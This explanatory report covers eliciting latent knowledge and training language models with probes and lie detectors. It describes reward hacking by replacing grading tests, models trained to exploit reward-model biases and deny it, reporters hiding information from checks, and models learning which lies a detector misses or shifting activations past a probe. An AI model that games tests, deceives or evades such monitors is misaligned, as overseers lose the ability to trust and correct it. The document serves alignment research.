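| A picture hides the theft, and the person falls for it | Yes | No | Yes |

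Both reporters match the labels in the first two rows, so collecting more cases like these can't distinguish them. They disagree in the third row, but there is no label to show which is right. In the last row, the label is wrong and matches the human simulator's answer. If 5 labels out of 10,000 are wrong in this way, the direct translator appears to make 5 mistakes and the human simulator appears to make none.

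This problem differs from evasion because nothing has trained the predictor to hide the theft. The reporter has learned to answer a different question from the one its developers intended. Farquhar and colleagues' probe, which tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone, is a small real example of a similar problem, although they trained it without labels.

Labels from better-informed people would help only to a limited extent. Suppose a person operates the vault, tampers with the camera and then labels the result. An observer might think of a few software flaws but miss the one the operator used, so a reporter that imitates the observer would get the answer wrong. But a better human simulator could check every flaw a person might think of. It would match all the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that nobody knows. Christiano, Cotra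 and Xu also consider using AI assistants to teach the operator such facts, but they object that teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor did.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might use some other difference between them. It would then minimize

answer loss + λ × penalty,

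where the answer loss measures how badly the reporter does on labeled questions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same answer loss, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty. For each penalty they propose, Christiano, Cotra and Xu try to describe a situation in which the human simulator would win.

**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts. A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the reporter's squared weights, might therefore favor the direct translator. But the mapping grows as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, while the human simulator stays the same size. It is easy to specify what counts as a person in the room if the predictor represents solid objects,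 but if it represents atoms or quantum fields, the direct translator has to specify which arrangements of them make up a person. If this makes the direct translator more complex than the human simulator, the penalty favors the human simulator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, to show more precisely how a direct translator can be more complex than a human simulator. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move around. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly.

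A penalty on computation time might favor the direct translator, because it can reuse work the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator has to reason through a person's model of the world to answer even one question. The penalty would fail if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about, because the human simulator's running time would then stay roughly constant. With a predictor of ten trillion variables, the direct translator might have to check so many of them that it takes longer. Harder questions don't necessarily help, since both reporters may be unable to decode, for instance, an encrypted message in the footage. Still, Christiano, Cotra and Xu find this penalty more promising than the one on complexity, because they can't rule out a set of training questions that would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

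**Inconsistency.** A set of answers can look suspicious even when each answer is plausible. In one example, some action sequences repeatedly access the same part of a computer's memory, which can corrupt neighboring memory and help to fake the footage. The predictor gives these sequences a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond. People notice the memory access but don't see why it matters, so they give each outcome a 1% chance. The footage looks fine in either case, so the predictor gives it about a 50% chance of looking fine.

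The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defense 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two were unrelated. The human simulator reports what a person would infer from the footage. Whenever the footage looks fine, a person would infer that either tampering or a successful defense had occurred and would consider them equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but almost never both. Unrelated events with those frequencies would occur together about 6% of the time, so training could penalize the human simulator for reporting both too rarely.

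A more sophisticated human simulator could adjust its answers to remove this pattern. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation. But a model only slightly better than people's own might be enough. If that model is twice the size of the human one and the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human one, the human simulator could run the smaller model many times and still use less computation than the direct translator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some other consistency check may still work.

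In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ELK proposals, which drew 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The center's *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group starts from two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Training might therefore reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state.

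A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 95% sure that the diamond was safe. The reporter converts the predictor's state into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and answers "no" if the number is below 0.05. In effect, it picks a possible world that the person would consider consistent with the footage and describes it. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, but they have nothing to do with whether the diamond is there. The reporter would still do well on the labeled cases, because people are nearly certain about those and almost every world it picks would match the label.

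Some of the prize-winning proposals tried to fix this by requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI system, for example in guessing the predictor's activations, since random answers would seem to be of little use. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Restricting it to a few possible answers and checking them for consistency would make this harder, though the reporter could then encode information in its answers about details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this last strategy could defeat, because the strategy requires a further pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter could encode information in such details.

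### How a reporter would supply a reward

The people rating plans for the vault could ask a trustworthy reporter whether the diamond would still be there and whether the footage would show what was really happening. They could then reject a plan that involved tampering even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also sketch a more general process in which people with AI assistants would score predicted outcomes by asking the reporter simple factual questions, such as whether the people in the footage are real and safe. Developers would train a reward model on these scores and use it to train another AI system.

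Karnofsky's proposal differs a little because it rewards honest answers instead of good outcomes. One way to apply a reporter here is to ask it the user's question and subtract a penalty from the model's reward if its answer disagrees with the model's. Suppose a model has written a program with a bug that the grader can't find. The grader gives 1 point if the model says there is no bug and 0 if it says there is one, and the penalty for disagreement is 2. A direct translator that reads the model's activations would report the bug, so the false answer would earn −1 and the honest one 0.

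A human simulator, a reporter that has learned to imitate human judgment, would report that there is no bug, because that is what the grader would conclude from looking at the program. The false answer would then keep its 1 point, while the honest one would fall to −2. The false answer would lead by three points, compared with one point if the developers had used no reporter, so the simulator would make the original problem worse.

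A chat model also differs from the vault in that the reward changes the network whose activations the reporter reads. In the vault, the predictor learns to predict footage accurately, and the ratings only determine which plan the system chooses. In a chat model, even a reporter that starts out as a direct translator could become inaccurate as training alters the activations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that their problem carries over almost unchanged to agents trained directly by reward, but most of their counterexamples are about whether training produces an honest reporter in the first place.

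### The worst-case standard and a reply

Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it would fail, even if that case is unlikely. A case counts as a failure only if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer, even though its predictions depend on the right one. They also require that the method add little to the cost of training, because developers might otherwise prefer a cheaper and riskier system.

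They chose this standard because a method that works on human-level AI systems may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also point out that testing ideas on paper is much faster than running experiments. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

The counterexamples therefore show that the methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found it plausible that the simplest method, training on easy questions, would produce a direct translator. The predictor already models what is happening, so translating that model may be the most natural way to answer questions.

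Rewarding honest reports also seems circular, because developers would have to know whether the model reported its beliefs accurately, which is the problem they set out to solve. One reply is that the reward does not have to be right every time. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answers. If most of those answers were honest, the model might learn to say what it believes and keep doing so on questions the reward never covered. It would not necessarily find the policy with the highest score, so an error in the reward would not automatically produce a dishonest model.

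A related argument is that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, makes the effect of a wrong reward less direct. PPO also trains the model to estimate future reward, and when rewards are rare, most of its updates depend on this estimate instead of the reward itself. But the estimate is learned from the same rewards, so it would probably pick up any consistent error in them. GRPO also doesn't use such an estimate.

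The reply is more convincing for random errors than for systematic ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 rewards are wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule predicts them, and a model that is always honest gets the reward 99% of the time, about as often as any simple rule could. If all 100 errors occur in cases where people are mistaken, a model that says what people would believe gets the reward every time. Training might still produce the honest model, but the reward now favors the other one. The choice of questions matters for a similar reason, since a model rewarded only on facts that are easy to check could learn to answer those correctly and make things up on other questions.

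Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept part of this reply. They write that if training favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would also tolerate some wrong labels. The main disagreement is therefore about which reporter training favors by default, and experiments can help settle it. Mallen and colleagues' results are encouraging, because probes trained on labeled easy questions carried over fairly well to hard ones that the model answered wrongly. This suggests that a usually correct reward may be good enough for some current models. The results are much weaker evidence about a model that knows things nobody can check, because Mallen and colleagues had to know the right answers to measure how well their probes did.

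### Training a model to review itself

A more recent approach trains the model to write its own report. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a second "honest persona" that reviews each answer after the model has written it. The paper describes a similar method from OpenAI, in which the model adds a confession to its answer and receives a separate reward for the confession's honesty. OpenAI's method changes the same weights that produce the answer. Dietz and colleagues instead put the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer, so it can't affect the answer.

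Once the answer is complete, they switch on the adapter, then add a special marker and a short instruction to review the answer for a particular problem, such as flattery or an attempt to gain influence. The honest persona then writes a review that ends with "pass" or "fail". The software removes the review from the conversation before the model's next turn.

Dietz and colleagues recognized that the honest persona might learn to imitate an outside reviewer, which is a form of the human simulator problem. They therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the training reviews, information that an outside reviewer would lack. For each task, they collected one answer after a neutral prompt and another after a prompt designed to encourage bad behavior. Claude saw both answers and both prompts. After filtering, they had 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 kinds of problem.

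Their main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One bias favors answers that mention countries' populations, even when those figures are irrelevant. Because the biases are fictional, an outside reviewer has no particular reason to suspect such an answer. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

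| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model without the honest persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The honest personas in the table were trained on the ordinary Llama's answers. Another version was trained on the altered model's own answers, without any examples of reward exploitation or closely related problems, and also averaged 96.0%. The honest persona apparently learned something more general than how to recognize the problems in its training data. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four instructions, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

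The ordinary Llama caught nearly half of the exploiting answers from the text alone, which means that many of them contained visible clues. It also had no training in writing reviews, which could explain part of its disadvantage. The content of the reviews is better evidence that the honest persona had access to the model's hidden knowledge, because the persona often named the invented biases, which did not appear in its training data. In an empty conversation, it sometimes listed the biases that the model had learned to exploit.

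The last two rows differ in whether the honest persona reads the exact activations that produced the answer, which matters for a reward based on internal states. An adapter that is on for the whole conversation changes how the model processes the answer during the review, so the persona reads different activations. If the adapter comes on only after the answer, the persona reads the original activations, but its average is lower. The corresponding version trained on the altered model's own answers caught 96.6% of exploiting answers but passed only 78.0% of clean ones, so a reward that used it would wrongly penalize the other 22%.

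Dietz and colleagues also compared the honest persona with linear probes on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. On problem types that appeared in the training data, the honest persona was right 93.9% of the time and the probe 88.2%. On other types, the figures were 90.6% and 81.0%.

However, the honest persona was very poor at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to report. This gap matters because the model that Wen and colleagues trained misled its evaluators with fabricated statistics, and catching such misleading outputs is one of the main reasons for looking inside models.

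A user can also try to manipulate the review. Dietz and colleagues used an automated tool to attack only the main model, and the honest persona did not fail in 30 attempts. When the tool targeted the honest persona directly, the attack succeeded after four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about the attack to the review instruction protected Qwen3-32B through 50 further attempts but did not protect Gemma 3 27B.

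Split Personality Training deals with part of the original problem by getting a model to reveal something it had learned to deny, in an answer a person can understand without interpreting activations. But it generates labels much as the vault operator does by tampering with the camera and then labeling the footage, so the same counterexample applies. An honest persona could learn to predict what a well-informed reviewer such as Claude would write, and would then miss anything such a reviewer could not understand. The invented biases can't test for this, because they are simple enough to describe in a sentence. Dietz and colleagues also used the honest persona only to audit a finished model, so their results don't show whether its reviews would stay accurate if developers used them as a reward.

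## How a detector's score enters training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda lists several ways to use a model's internals in training. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss and send gradients through the probe, add the score to the reward without sending gradients through the probe, or alter the activations directly. They can also retrain the probe regularly while doing any of these.

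Developers can alter the activations without a score, for example by adding a fixed "steering" vector or by removing the part along an unwanted direction w, which replaces the activation vector h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. The other methods do use a score. Besides the methods on Nanda's list, developers can compute the score on a frozen copy of the model, use it to label preference pairs, or use it to decide which answers to drop. These choices determine whether training acts on the model's words, its activations or both.

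### Adding the score to the loss

The most direct method adds the score to the loss, the number that training reduces:

loss = task loss + λ × s(h),

where s(h) is the dishonesty score for activations h and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the model's weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A probe is a simple formula, so the software can follow its score back to the activations and from there to the weights of every earlier layer. For a logistic probe with weights w, the gradient with respect to the activations is s(1 − s)w. Every training step therefore pushes the activations in the direction −w, straight towards the side that the probe classifies as honest.

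The toy probe with w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1 gives the activations (2, −1) a score of 0.73. Moving the activations to about (0.20, −2.12) lowers the score to 0.27. If later layers make little use of the probe's direction, or adjust to the shift, the model can still write the same lie.

The software computes the penalty on existing text, either from a dataset or from an earlier sample, so the penalty can't directly favor a different answer. Because the words are fixed, only a change in the activations can lower the score. Developers would hope that the model uses the same direction to decide what to write, so that pushing its activations towards "honest" also changes its later answers.

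*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this hope usually fails. A behavior such as cheating on a task probably depends on many parts of the network, while the probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can rotate that direction slightly much more easily than it can rebuild the circuits behind the behavior. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports an outcome of this kind for harmful content. The probe was frozen while the models whose activations it read were trained against it. The models kept producing mostly harmful text, and their activations moved across the probe's boundary, though a linear probe could still detect harmfulness in them.

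Nanda expects gradient descent to take the easiest path, so a probe has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on the task. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behavior is to learn.

### Subtracting a live detector's score from the reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can instead subtract the score from the reward:

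R = r − λs,

where r is the task reward and s is the live detector's score for the answer. They can use the score itself, which makes the penalty proportional, or replace it with 1 for flagged answers and 0 for the rest. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried both. In either case, training treats the penalty as a plain number and does not calculate how a change in the activations would reduce it.

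The consequence follows from the formula for the average dishonesty score of the answers to a prompt x, which is the sum of π(y | x) × s(y) over all possible answers y. Both factors depend on the model's weights. By the product rule, the gradient of the average is

Σ s(y) ∇π(y | x) + Σ π(y | x) ∇s(y).

The first sum describes how the average score changes when the model writes high-scoring answers less often, and the second describes how it changes when the same answers get lower scores. A penalty in the reward treats s(y) as a constant, so it uses only the first sum. A penalty in the loss, computed on existing answers, uses only the second.

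The same is true of a single GRPO update. If two answers to a prompt have identical words, the model processes them identically, so the probe gives them the same score and they receive the same advantage. Reinforcement therefore selects among texts. Activations also change, as a side effect of the weight changes that make a text more likely.

This argument follows from the formulas, not from an experiment. It assumes that the same weights produce and score all the answers in an update, that the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, and that processing involves no randomness. It also doesn't establish how large the side effects are. If lies that escape the detector tend to come from a particular internal state, making those lies more likely could strengthen that state elsewhere. Wong and colleagues measured such effects by running the probe on the trained model's and the original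 model's activations for the same text and comparing the scores. Under a reward penalty, the scores drifted downwards even though no gradient passed through the probe.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, another LessWrong post, argues that reinforcement learning can reach the same result as a penalty in the loss, only more slowly. The argument is that the activations are as much a part of the policy as the words, and training will reinforce anything that earns reward without detection. A commenter replies that one can rotate a model's activations and adjust the weights that read them so that the policy stays the same. In the toy example, a quarter-turn takes (2, −1) to (−1, −2), and the score falls from 0.73 to 0.13. The commenter argues that a penalty in the reward encourages actions that don't trigger the probe, but not different activations for the same actions.

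Both are partly right. The rotated model would earn more reward on average, so it is a better solution under R. But the update doesn't push the model towards that rotation, because it only compares answers from the same unrotated model. If the activations drift that way for some other reason, the reward won't push them back.

They also disagree about how quickly training would find lies that the detector misses. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a case with 32 answers, of which an accurate probe flags 16. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. If 16 answers were honest and 16 were lies, a weaker probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of honest answers would leave about 13 honest answers and 3 lies unflagged. The argument is strongest at the start of training, because as the lies the probe catches become rarer, the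 ones it misses make up a growing share of those that remain.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* responds that even one undetected lie in 10,000 answers would not be rare enough. For scale, Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each of 400 steps in their coding experiments, or 102,400 in total. At that rate, about ten undetected lies would appear even if training never made them more common. Ten may not be enough to change a model, but commercial training runs can be far larger.

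Commenters under Nanda's post disagree about whether leaving out the gradient is safer. One guesses that reinforcement learning would be worse because the model might learn to evade probes in general, whereas training with a gradient through one probe would probably disable only that probe. Nanda writes that he doesn't know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients.

### Scoring the text with a frozen copy

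Developers can also compute the score on an unchanging copy of the model:

R = r − λs₀,

where s₀ is the score that the detector gives when the frozen copy reads the policy's answer. This score does not depend on the policy's current weights, so the second sum in the gradient is zero. A rotation of the policy's activations would earn nothing. The policy can still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy.

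Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use a frozen copy to train a model to correct or retract its own false claims. Their probe estimates the probability that a correction or retraction succeeded, so a high score is good. Instead of adding the terms, they multiply them:

R = legibility × substantiveness × probe score.

The unchanged model judges the first two by reading the text. Multiplying the scores means that an illegible answer gets no reward even if it fools the probe, whereas if they were added, a good probe score could make up for poor writing. Prasad and colleagues report that their model learned the intended task instead of evading the probe, though they say more training could change that.

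Using a frozen copy removes part of the appeal of basing rewards on internal states. Suppose the policy writes a sentence early in training because it believes it, and later writes the same sentence to mislead. The frozen copy gives both the same score because it processes the same words, whereas a live detector could in principle distinguish them.

The frozen-copy method resembles ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is also a separate network that reads only the policy's text. One commenter under Nanda's post points out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on a network's last layer. With a frozen-copy detector, however, developers leave the network unchanged and fit only the probe, often on a middle layer. The probe may therefore use knowledge that human ratings would not have taught a reward model.

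A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks a gradient through the probe as the least promising method, a live detector in the reward as better, and a frozen copy as better still. This ranking makes sense if the main concern is that training will change the policy's activations to suit the probe. A developer more concerned about intentions the model acquires during training has a reason to prefer a live detector.

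### How large the penalty must be

Both reward formulas require a choice of λ. Suppose the policy gives four answers to a prompt: an honest answer, an obvious lie, a subtle lie that the detector barely detects, and a refusal. The last three columns of the table show each answer's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Task reward | Dishonesty score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
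|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.150 | +0.075 | +0.975 |
| Obvious lie | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.250 | −0.325 | −2.625 |
| Subtle lie | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.250 | +0.375 | +0.875 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.350 | −0.125 | +0.775 |

Without a penalty, training favors both lies. At λ = 1, training discourages the obvious lie and slightly favors the honest answer, but it favors the subtle lie five times as much. Once the policy stops writing obvious lies, the average reward of the remaining three answers is higher. The honest answer's advantage then falls from +0.075 to −0.033, so training starts to discourage it.

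The honest answer earns more reward than the subtle lie when 0.6 − 0.1λ is greater than 1.0 − 0.2λ, which requires λ to be above 4. In general, λ has to exceed the difference in task reward between the lie and the honest answer, divided by the difference in their dishonesty scores. If the detector scores the lie no higher than the honest answer, no value of λ is large enough to make the honest answer earn more.

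Even at λ = 5, the subtle lie has an advantage of +0.875, close to the honest answer's +0.975, because the obvious lie lowers the group's average so much. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces these advantages to about 0.58 and 0.64. At first, then, a large penalty mainly trains the model to avoid obvious lies. Training clearly favors the honest answer only after the obvious lies are gone. The advantages before the division are then +0.1 for the honest answer, 0 for the subtle lie and −0.1 for the refusal.

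A large λ also makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose the detector mistakenly gives the honest answer a score of 0.9 5% of the time, raising its average score from 0.10 to 0.14. The honest answer then needs a λ above about 6.7 to beat the subtle lie, but the refusal still scores 0.1 and beats the honest answer once λ exceeds 5. No value of λ makes honesty the best choice on average, and the same is true for any false alarm rate above about 4%. At 12.5%, the honest answer's average score equals the subtle lie's, so no penalty can favor the honest answer even over the subtle lie. These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but a large penalty could easily favor refusals in practice because they often contain few claims for a detector to flag.

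Wong and colleagues make a similar calculation for programming problems on which a model can cheat by replacing the tests that grade its code. Cheating earns 3.5 points. An honest attempt earns 0.5 if the program runs and 3 more if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time, for an average of about 1.55. If a detector is right 90% of the time and flagged answers lose 3 points, cheating earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. By the same arithmetic, cheating earns more on average when the detector's accuracy is below 82.5%.

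Their deception probe, trained on unrelated data, fell short of that. At a cutoff chosen to flag 5% of honest answers in the probe's validation data, it flagged 9.6% of the programs that didn't cheat and 51% of those that did. At a looser cutoff, chosen to flag 10% of honest answers, it flagged 39.7% of the programs that didn't cheat and 88% of those that did. With a penalty of 3, cheating would still earn more than an honest attempt, by about 0.7 points at the first cutoff and 0.5 at the second. A penalty just above 4 would make honest attempts earn more at the looser cutoff, but it would also take about 1.6 points from the average honest attempt, slightly more than the attempt earns. A worthless answer that never triggered the probe would then do as well as an honest attempt. With large penalties, some of Wong and colleagues' models did end up giving only incorrect answers.

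### Labeling preference pairs

Developers can also use the detector before training starts. For each prompt, they take two answers, calculate r − λs for both, and label the one with the higher total as preferred. They then train on the pairs with DPO. The detector's score affects the labels but does not appear in the DPO loss. The policy cannot change existing labels, so it gains nothing by changing its activations. Live and frozen-copy detectors are equivalent here unless developers collect new pairs during training and score them with the current model.

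A preference label records which answer is preferred, but not by how much. At λ = 5, the honest answer in the table leads the subtle lie by 0.1 and the obvious lie by 3.6, but both comparisons produce the same label. Developers can keep some of this information by choosing the preferred answer at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. The honest answer would then win about 52% of comparisons with the subtle lie and 97% with the obvious one. At λ = 1, the subtle lie scores higher than the honest answer, so if the higher-scoring answer were always preferred, every such pair would train the model to lie.

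Another option is to fit a reward model to the labels and use it in GRPO. The policy would then optimize against a model that imitates the detector, and that model would have the detector's mistakes as well as some of its own. Cundy and Gleave's experiments use preference labels that depend on a lie detector.

Some evidence suggests that preference training preserves the information that probes read. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after training with DPO but not after supervised fine-tuning. The paper does not establish why. Toxicity is easy to recognize from the words alone, so the finding may not extend to lies that look like honest answers.

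### Dropping flagged answers

A detector can also act as a filter, flagging answers whose dishonesty score exceeds a cutoff. Developers give every flagged answer an advantage of zero and apply GRPO's formula to the rest, using the mean and standard deviation of the unflagged rewards only. How far a score is above or below the cutoff has no effect. In Wong and colleagues' version, flagged answers still count towards the KL penalty.

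Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, so the detector flags only the obvious lie in the table, and developers drop that answer. The other three answers have an average task reward of about 0.67. Before division by the standard deviation, the honest answer has an advantage of −0.07, the subtle lie +0.33 and the refusal −0.27. If developers had kept the obvious lie and subtracted 1 from its reward, the honest answer's advantage would have been +0.10. Dropping a lie removes the reward for it but doesn't punish it, so the honest answer doesn't benefit from being compared with a penalized lie.

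This weaker signal may also be an advantage. Wong and colleagues found that activations drifted under reward penalties but not when they dropped answers flagged by the probe. They attribute this to the penalty giving the model more information about the detector and a stronger incentive to evade it. However, dropping flagged answers did not stop the model from cheating in ways the probe already missed, because those answers stayed in the group and kept their full task reward.

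A detector that flags many answers also effectively reduces the number of examples in each update. If it flags 15 of 16 answers to a prompt, the remaining one has nothing to be compared with, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### What it costs to record activations

Using a model's internal states in training also means changing the training software. Nanda called this a "massive pain" at leading companies, whose systems are highly optimized. A commenter under his post asked why it would be hard to run the model over an answer, apply a probe and add the output to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. Developers could apply the probe while the model writes, which complicates the sampling software, or run the model again over the finished answer, which is easier to build but adds computation. He still expected companies to resist because large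 training runs are delicate and mistakes are expensive. Another commenter estimated that the change would take "at most a few days" and carry little risk. That commenter also thought regularly retraining the probe would be manageable, while Nanda expected it to be much more awkward.

A linear probe that reads 5,000 activations needs only 5,000 multiplications per token, compared with billions for the language model. At two bytes per activation, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token answer take up 10 megabytes, or about 2.6 gigabytes for a batch of 256 answers. Developers can avoid storing them by applying the probe immediately and keeping only the score. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard it is to modify a particular company's software.

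Wong and colleagues show that training with a probe is manageable on a small scale. They generated answers with a program called vLLM and recorded activations for the probe with a separate program from Hugging Face. A training run took 8 to 12 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, and most of the variation came from waiting for outside language models that served as judges. Their model had only 4 billion parameters, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A company that spreads a much larger model over many chips may face problems that they didn't.

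Using a frozen copy means keeping a second model in memory, but training with a KL penalty often requires one anyway. If the probe reads the reference model, the same forward pass could produce both the activations and the reference probabilities. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the policy's own activations after training, so they didn't need the second model to choose among answers at deployment.

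A probe can also save money if the alternative is an expensive judge. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,064 for the same work, roughly 90 times as much. They still needed Gemini to label the probes' training examples, and a cheaper judge would narrow the gap.

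## Preference training with a lie detector

Training a model on preference pairs labeled with a lie detector could teach it to tell the truth, or teach it which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave tested this with Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a procedure in which the detector's output determines which answers an expert checks.

SOLiD assumes two kinds of labeler. Cheap labelers can't recognize lies and tend to prefer them, because a dishonest answer can claim to have solved problems that the model can't solve. Expensive labelers recognize lies and reject them. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the work, Cundy suggests that checking one transcript from a coding assistant in detail could cost thousands of dollars. SOLiD therefore sends an answer to an expensive labeler only if the detector flags it.

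### From detector scores to labels

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset called DolusChat, with about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example has a user's question, a truthful answer, a deceptive answer, and a system prompt (background instructions for the assistant) that lists several facts, at least one of which the assistant has a reason to hide. The example of the finance chief who asks whether anything unusual has happened comes from this dataset. In the original, the deceptive answer flatly denies any incident.

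The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train the lie detector and another 5% for the final test, which left 58,500 pairs for preference training. The detector was a logistic regression probe on the model's middle layer, which read the activations at the last token of each answer. Its AUROC was 0.993. They used the same probe throughout and varied only the cutoff. At the strictest cutoff, the probe caught about 35% of lies. At the loosest, it caught 99.8% but could flag about a quarter of the truthful answers.

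A formula stood in for the labelers. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The Bradley–Terry model turns these rewards into the probability that the labeler prefers the lie:

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / [exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)].

This is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, for an undetected lie and e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or about 12%, for a detected one. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, which does not follow from their formula and would require a reward of about −2 for detected lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up from the same group (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), uses the same rewards and correctly gives about 12%.

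Cundy and Gleave then fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty. Next, they either ran DPO on the pairs or fitted a reward model to the labels and ran GRPO against it, with eight answers per prompt and β = 0.1. The frozen-copy detector affected training only through the labels. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers to new prompts were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

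SOLiD saves little expert time when lies are common, but it is more useful when they are rare. If half of 120,000 answers are lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would send 48,600 answers to the expert. Now suppose that only 10% of the answers are lies, and that a detector that takes less work to build catches 80% of them and flags 5% of truthful answers. Fitting and using this detector takes 18,000 expert checks. The same number of checks on randomly chosen answers would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55, more than for the truth. (Cundy and Gleave print 1.475, but their formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, the average reward for a lie would be −0.4, provided that the model doesn't learn which lies the detector misses.

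### The threshold for honesty

Under GRPO, the trained model's honesty depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. When the rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive. At high rates, most were honest. This threshold is approximate, since an appendix puts it at around 60%. Under DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed below 25% for realistic true positive rates.

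Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models more closely, on 100 prompts each. The middle columns of the table can be calculated from the number of training pairs and the rewards.

| True positive rate | Undetected lies in training pairs | Pairs in which the lie is preferred | Average reward for a lie | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 25,155 | 38% | 0.29 | 93% (GRPO) |
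| 82% | 10,530 | 23% | −0.46 | 15% (DPO) |
| 95% | 2,925 | 15% | −0.85 | 8% (GRPO) |

The first row is surprising, because the labels favor the truth in 62% of pairs and yet the model lied almost every time. Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the average reward of a lie but do not work out when lying would pay. If the detector catches every kind of lie with the same probability t, a lie earns

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

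on average. The truth earns 1, so lying pays only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, which means a true positive rate below one third. Counting labels gives a similar answer, since the lie wins more than half of the comparisons only when the rate is below about 38%.

The observed threshold is far higher than either figure, which suggests that the model learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector misses. If a detector catches 70% of the lies in the dataset, the model has to find lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time. The model in the first row went well beyond that, with almost all its answers scoring below the cutoff used in labeling, so most of its lies would have earned the full 2 points.

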